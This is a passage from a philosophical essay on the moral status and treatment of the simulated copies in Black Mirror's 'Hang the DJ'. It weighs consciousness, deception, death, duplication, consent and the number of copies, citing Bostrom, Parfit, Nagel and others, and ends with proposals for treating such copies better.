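The dispute hardly affects Frank and Amy. If an emulation has the same experiences as the original brain, it has the good and bad ones too, including Amy's irritation with Lenny, her anger at Frank and her pleasure at seeing him again. Singer and Chalmers would both say she has moral status. They would disagree only about a copy that was conscious but not sentient, and nothing in the episode suggests that Frank or Amy is such a copy.

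Chalmers then asks whether it would be acceptable to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He says no, provided that the five are full simulations and therefore conscious. He suggests that anyone who finds it absurd to sacrifice a human for computer processes imagine that we are in a simulation, and consider whether it would be acceptable for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of themselves.

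He uses the same argument against the idea that simulated people count for less because their world is inside another one, or because they don't last long. The argument works well against the first reason, since being in a simulation would not make our own pain any milder. It is less decisive about short lives, because people often think a longer life contains more of value. But that suggests a copy has less to lose, not that its interests count for less while it exists, since Frank's year with Nicola would be as long for him as a year is for anyone.

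### What kind of copy a phone app could make

All this applies to brain emulations, but the users in "Hang the DJ" have only an app on their phones, and none of them seems to have had a brain scan. If the app works from messages, photos and dating history, its copies are more likely to be behavioural models, which predict what Frank and Amy would do without reproducing how their brains work.

The replacement argument does not apply to language models that imitate people, because it depends on keeping the brain's organisation the same while the material changes. A language model playing Amy might give the same answers she would, but its parts would not correspond to her neurons, so nobody could turn her brain into the model by replacing one neuron at a time. This does not show that the model is unconscious, but anyone who claims it is conscious needs a different argument.

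Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), it is a mainstream view among leading experts that there is a substantial probability of conscious AI in the near term, though he also lists Seth, Godfrey-Smith, Block and Searle among the prominent doubters. Someone could therefore doubt that the app emulates brains and still give its copies some chance of being conscious.

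The drama leaves much less doubt about the copies on screen. Viewers see Frank look up the expiry date behind Amy's back and Amy grow numb as one 36-hour partner follows another. These private moments would make little sense if neither of them were experiencing anything, so within the story we can fairly treat them as conscious. But Brooker can decide that his characters have feelings, and human actors play them. A real company could show its customers equally moving scenes generated by a program that felt nothing.

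### Acting on a small chance

Suppose someone gives the copies a 1% chance of being conscious. They could reach this figure by assuming a 10% chance that the app uses brain emulations, using Godfrey-Smith's 10% as the chance that such emulations are conscious, and ignoring every other way the copies could be conscious. One match uses 2,000 copies, so the expected number of moral patients is 1% of 2,000, or 20.

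The copies all run on the same software, so almost certainly either all of them would be conscious or none would. The expected number of 20 therefore doesn't mean that about 20 copies would be conscious. It reflects a 99% chance that the app has created no moral patients and a 1% chance that it has created 2,000. If each copy had an independent 1% chance, the app would be practically certain to create at least one.

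This affects which precautions are worth taking. Cutting the runs from 1,000 to 35 would reduce the expected number of moral patients from 20 to 0.7, but the chance of having created any would still be 1%. To lower that chance, the makers would have to use a different kind of model, such as one less like a brain.

Seth, who doubts that ordinary computers can be conscious, still argues that nobody should set out to create conscious AI. He says success would be an "ethical disaster" because it would create beings who might suffer, possibly in fast-growing numbers. Taken literally, his rule would not forbid the app, because its makers only want to predict a match. A rule that forbade it would have to cover anyone who knowingly runs a serious risk of creating conscious beings, whatever their aim.

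The main objection to such caution is that it could do harm and no good if the systems are not conscious. Seth himself warns that people might give AI systems rights they don't need and so lose some control over them for no good reason, or care about them at the expense of beings who can really suffer. These worries are serious for AI systems that do important work or could be dangerous, but much weaker for a dating app, whose makers could use a cruder model and fewer copies. Users would then have a less reliable compatibility score when deciding whether to approach someone.

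## Whether confining, ending and multiplying the copies would wrong them

If the copies are moral patients and have the feelings they show on screen, they have three separate complaints against the app's makers, who confine and deceive them, put them through unhappy relationships such as the year with Nicola, and end them. Remedying one complaint would leave the others. A copy who lived in freedom and comfort, for example, could still object to dying young.

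In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) give a longer list of possible wrongs, using the example of Emma, an imaginary brain emulation. Her developers confine her, watch her, alter her goals and secretly place her in a virtual environment to find out whether she is safe. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which such treatment could be wrong, including deception, the infliction of suffering and wrongful destruction. The app's makers have a less serious purpose, matchmaking, than Emma's developers, who are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

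### Confinement and deception

The copies live behind a wall, under threat of banishment. The app misleads them by placing them in a virtual world that looks ordinary and by having Coach promise them a partner for life.

In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) considers whether it is wrong to let people believe that a virtual world is the ordinary one. He thinks a simulated life is worth no less than any other, provided its subjects make their own choices and share their world with others who do too. He takes the deception more seriously, though he allows that future simulators might think "the boon of existence" outweighs it. He sees nothing wrong with a tired worker choosing a two-day virtual holiday in the Napoleonic wars and forgetting, while it lasts, that it is a holiday. That worker deceives only himself, whereas the app's users never enter the simulation and only the copies are deceived.

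Coach's promise seems worse than the virtual scenery. A copy can enjoy dinner or fall in love without knowing what the world is made of, and that ignorance doesn't make the dinner or the love worse. But the copies put up with bad partners because they expect a good one at the end, who doesn't exist. The app gets them to live through something they would probably refuse if they knew the truth.

The makers can't tell the copies the truth beforehand, because a copy who knew that rebels pass the test might rebel in order to pass. They could tell the copies after the test, but only if they let them live on.

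### Unhappy relationships

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that some limited harms to simulated characters might be justified if we could permissibly treat humans the same way in similar circumstances. A television company can pay volunteers to live with someone they dislike, but it has to tell them what they are signing up for and let them go home. Frank never signed up, and he can't leave Nicola without risking banishment.

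Bostrom and Shulman add that there may be less excuse for harming digital minds, since it may be easier to design them to achieve the same goal without suffering. The app has to keep Frank and Amy apart, because they can't defy an authority that gives them what they want. But it could do this by pairing Frank with somebody pleasant for a month, instead of with a partner who despises him for a year. The makers might answer that people's choices after a bad year reveal more about them, but they would need evidence that the extra misery improves the prediction.

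### Death or forgetting

The copies dissolve painlessly, moments after they escape together. In his 1970 essay "Death", the philosopher Thomas Nagel explained how a painless death can still be bad for the person who dies. On this "deprivation account", death is bad because it deprives the person of the good things they would have had by living longer, even if they never feel the loss. Nagel compares such a death to a brain injury that leaves an intelligent adult as happy as a well-fed baby. The patient doesn't mind, but has suffered a great misfortune. Bradley and Saad apply the account to digital minds.

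How much Frank and Amy lose when the program stops depends on the life they would otherwise have had. If the app's score means what its users think it means, they would have had a long and happy life together, so the best-matched copies lose the most. The makers decided when the program stops, so its stopping is a weak reason for them to say that the copies had no future to lose.

Other writers have argued that losing a short-lived copy is closer to forgetting than to dying. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a future economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em with too much to do makes a temporary copy called a "spur", which works on a task, often for about an hour, and then ends or retires. Ems see a spur's ending as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*,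 Hanson says a spur could think of itself as a creature with a short and hateful life or as part of a larger person who won't remember this part. He expects ems to adopt the second attitude because it helps them get along. But even if the attitude is useful, that isn't evidence that it is correct.

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes a spur who objects. He wakes in a hotel room and learns in a video call with his original that he is the temporary copy and has half a report to write. The original tells him that he will go to sleep that night and wake up as usual, minus one day's memories. The copy says, "I still think this might be dying." The original eventually offers him a slowed-down retirement or an ordinary life as a sort of identical twin.

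The philosophical argument for the forgetting view comes from Derek Parfit's "branch-line case". A machine scans Parfit and builds an exact Replica of him on Mars, but it also damages his heart, so he will die within days. By videophone, the Replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit thinks psychological connections, such as continuing memories, intentions and traits, are what matter in survival. The Replica shares nearly all of these with the dying man, so Parfit concludes that the dying man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. He admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He also says that if the two had lived apart for forty years, the Replica's survival would be a much poorer substitute for the man's own.

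The philosopher David Velleman, who quotes the case in *Persons in Prospect*, thinks Parfit is wrong even about the first few days. He holds that the connections that matter for survival are ones that let a person remember an experience from the inside. The dying man and the Replica have no such connections, because once they separate, neither can remember what the other goes through.

Even if Parfit is right, his argument does little to justify ending the app's copies. The spur, Karnofsky's copy and the dying Parfit each lose at most a few days of memories, and someone else keeps the rest. Amy's copy remembers only her life under the System, and the real Amy inherits none of those memories. They are all lost when the simulation ends, and the app keeps only one more rebellion in its count.

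The real Amy shares the copy's character, which matters to some degree on Parfit's view. She may also be about to fall in love with Frank, as the copy did. But identical twins can also be very alike, and we don't regard the death of one as merely a loss of memory for the other.

*Eigenism* (2026) turns Parfit's idea into a formula for what an AI should care about. The AI should multiply each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to it, and try to make the sum as large as possible. By this formula, Amy's copy has some reason to be glad about the meeting in the bar, but less than a spur has to be glad about its original's future. But what a copy should care about doesn't settle what the makers owe her, and they can't discount her life because somebody similar is doing well.

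### Whether a thousand runs are a thousand times worse

Even if it is wrong to do this to one pair of copies, doing it to 1,000 pairs might not be 1,000 times as bad, since some philosophers have doubted that exact copies have separate experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification.

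Bostrom defends Duplication by imagining that somebody copies a brain in severe pain. According to Unification, the copy adds no pain to the world, so pain is no reason to object to making it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. He also thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause additional pain or pleasure.

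Bostrom and Shulman say that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) also treats each running copy of an AI as a separate subject, though it allows that copies that share information might form a larger whole.

Counting experiences inside a computer may be harder than this suggests. In the physicist Anthony Aguirre's parable *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn tries to make a man suffer by simulating him. It finds a way to calculate his state at any moment without calculating the moments in between. If it calculates only a tenth of the moments, does he suffer a tenth as much? If it writes down the equations and never solves them, does he suffer at all? The djinn can't say when the suffering begins. The parable raises doubts about whether computing more steps means more suffering, but it doesn't show that separate full runs share one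 experience.

We can mostly avoid the question with this app. Bostrom points out that if two identical computers run the same simulated mind in the same simulated world from the same starting point, with no randomness, the runs never diverge. A thousand such runs would all end the same way, so the score would have to be 0% or 100%, and the makers could learn which from the first run. The other 999 would be useful only if something varied between runs. The result of 998 rebellions and two failures shows that something did. Strictly, this proves only that there were at least two different histories, because one could have occurred 998 times and the other twice. But the makers would have had no reason to run repeats. Even a believer in Unification has to count two runs separately if the copies experience different things in them.

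The runs could still match for long stretches. If the app changes nothing until the eve of pairing day, all 1,000 Franks live through exactly the same year with Nicola. Bostrom would count that year 1,000 times, and a believer in Unification would count it only once. An efficient app would simulate the year once, save the result and start all 1,000 endings from there, so Frank would have one bad year on either view.

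If the app simulates every run in full and the one on screen is typical, the copies live more than 2,000 person-years in total, about 25 lifetimes of 80 years. If Nicola and Lenny also have full minds, her year and his nine months in each run add 1,750 person-years. Running the simulations faster doesn't reduce these totals, since Bostrom and Shulman hold that the same computation in half the time gives the same experience.

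That total is for testing one couple. An app that tested each of 100 women with each of 100 men would simulate 10,000 couples, for more than 20 million person-years in total.

### The defence that the copies would not otherwise exist

The makers could say that the copies have lives worth living and would not have existed without the app. Frank and Amy fall in love, and they might well choose their short lives over never existing.

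The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses a reply to this kind of defence, Gregory Kavka's slave-child case. A couple sign a contract to have a child and give it to a rich man as a slave, for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. The slave child is therefore no worse off than if they had refused, yet the couple's act seems outrageous.

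Philosophers disagree about why. Some say the couple exploit the child, or violate the child's right not to be born a slave. Others say causing someone pain harms them even if it doesn't leave them worse off overall. Parfit objected to the argument from rights, saying that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect have waived the right. David Boonin accepts that the couple's choice to have the child is not wrong. He thinks we confuse the case with ordinary ones, in which a bad life means that somebody has made a person worse off.

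In *The Ethics of Procreation*, Kazez (2010) asks whether causing the bad in someone's life is justified if the good slightly outweighs it. She imagines skipping her medicine and becoming wildly fun and wildly nasty to her children, giving them one more minute of fun than of misery. She doubts this would be permissible. One commenter on her post replies that if the child thinks the good in his life is worth the bad, his parents' choice has already compensated him.

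The app's makers have a weaker defence than Kavka's couple, because the couple can't have the same child in freedom, whereas the app could start the same copies of Frank and Amy in a kinder world. The makers also go on controlling the copies' lives after creating them, so they resemble the slave owner as well as the parents. Even if it was permissible to have the child, the owner can't justify keeping him enslaved on the grounds that the child would otherwise not exist. Likewise, the makers need a separate justification for ending the copies.

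### The defence that the users agreed

If the users know about the simulations and agree to them, they are permitting the use of their data and likeness, which they are entitled to do. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme for AI imitations of particular people, lists the consent of the people imitated among its ethical concerns. But the real Amy can't consent on behalf of the copy who has to live with Lenny for nine months in her place.

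Karnofsky's temporary copy remembers arranging to make a copy and still protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" Frank and Amy's copies don't even remember arranging to be copied. To get something closer to their consent, the app's makers could ask each user, "Would you accept this if you woke up as one of the copies?" The copies have the user's character, so the user's answer would be an informed guess about what they would say, but still only a guess. A copy should also be able to withdraw.

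Bostrom and Shulman say that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They also warn that consent is not always enough protection, because a company could design minds that agree to anything, or make many copies of one unusually obliging person. Using only the most compliant copies would also make the dating app less accurate, since it measures a couple's compatibility by how often their copies rebel.

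### The defence that the users benefit

Many people will object that the app uses the copies merely as means, which Immanuel Kant held that we must never do to a person. VanArendonk's description of the copies as martyrs is close to this objection. We use a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the fare and can go home afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thought that people deserve equal respect because each of them can govern their own conduct by reason. Amy does something very like this when she decides that her world is a test and refuses to obey it, but the app adds her refusal to its tally and deletes her.

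Kazez suggests that using people can't be the whole explanation of what is wrong in Kavka's case. She imagines a couple visiting a country where every child born becomes a slave at 18. They have a child there simply because they want one. They don't use the child for anything, but she still thinks they make a mistake.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, has no rule against using people and would consider the app justified if the benefits to the users outweigh the harm to the copies. Suppose that a good match gives each user fifty happier years, or 100 person-years in all. That benefit is small compared with the more than 2,000 person-years that the copies live, if those lives are bad on balance. If they are good on balance, many consequentialists would count them as a further benefit, and might want the app to run more copies for longer.

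But a consequentialist also has to compare the app with the alternatives. Kinder simulations could give the users a similar score with less suffering. The users are in the same bar, so they could also learn a lot about each other by having a drink together.

### How the app could treat the copies better

The easiest improvement is to use fewer runs. Thirty-five runs like the one on screen would involve about 70 person-years instead of 2,000, and the score would still be precise enough for most users. But the copies in those 35 runs would have the same complaints.

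Making the simulated world kinder would solve some of these problems. Bostrom and Shulman propose that people who create AIs able to judge their own existence should design and treat them so that they are likely to approve of having been created. They add that we should avoid creating miserable minds even if those minds would approve, since a designer could build in the approval. The makers could do a few trial runs, tell the copies everything at the end, and ask whether they are glad to have existed. Amy might say yes when she reaches the top of the wall with Frank, but be less glad once she learns that she has only a few seconds left.

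The makers could also save the copies instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what would count as death for a being that could be restored from storage. On Nagel's account, a saved copy who is never restarted loses as much as a deleted one. If she is restarted, though, the pause may harm her very little. A human who slept for fifty years would wake to find friends and family gone, but everyone Amy's copy knows is in the simulation and could be paused with her.

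The best outcome for the copies would be to go on living together beyond the wall. This could be cheap. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so 2,000 copies at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as two at full speed. The copies wouldn't notice that they were slow. But one of their years would take 1,000 of ours, so if the company went bankrupt after 20 years, they would have lived for only about a week. Hanson also says that instability in the outside world limits how long slow retirees can expect to live. The makers would have to provide for the copies in a way that outlasted the company, or pay more to run them faster.

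All of this costs money and produces no extra matches, so companies might not do it voluntarily. Dainton doubts that a ban on lifelike simulations would last, because the public and powerful businesses would want them. Requiring decent treatment might meet less resistance than a ban, but somebody would have to check what happened inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access, which would report any crimes it found and then erase its memories of the inspection to protect the owner's privacy.

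*Identity from the Outside* proposes that researchers who create agents with something at stake publish a position on the agents' moral status before making them in large numbers, and revise it as they learn more. A company could adopt this rule on its own. The app's makers would then have to decide what they owed the copies before running the first thousand.
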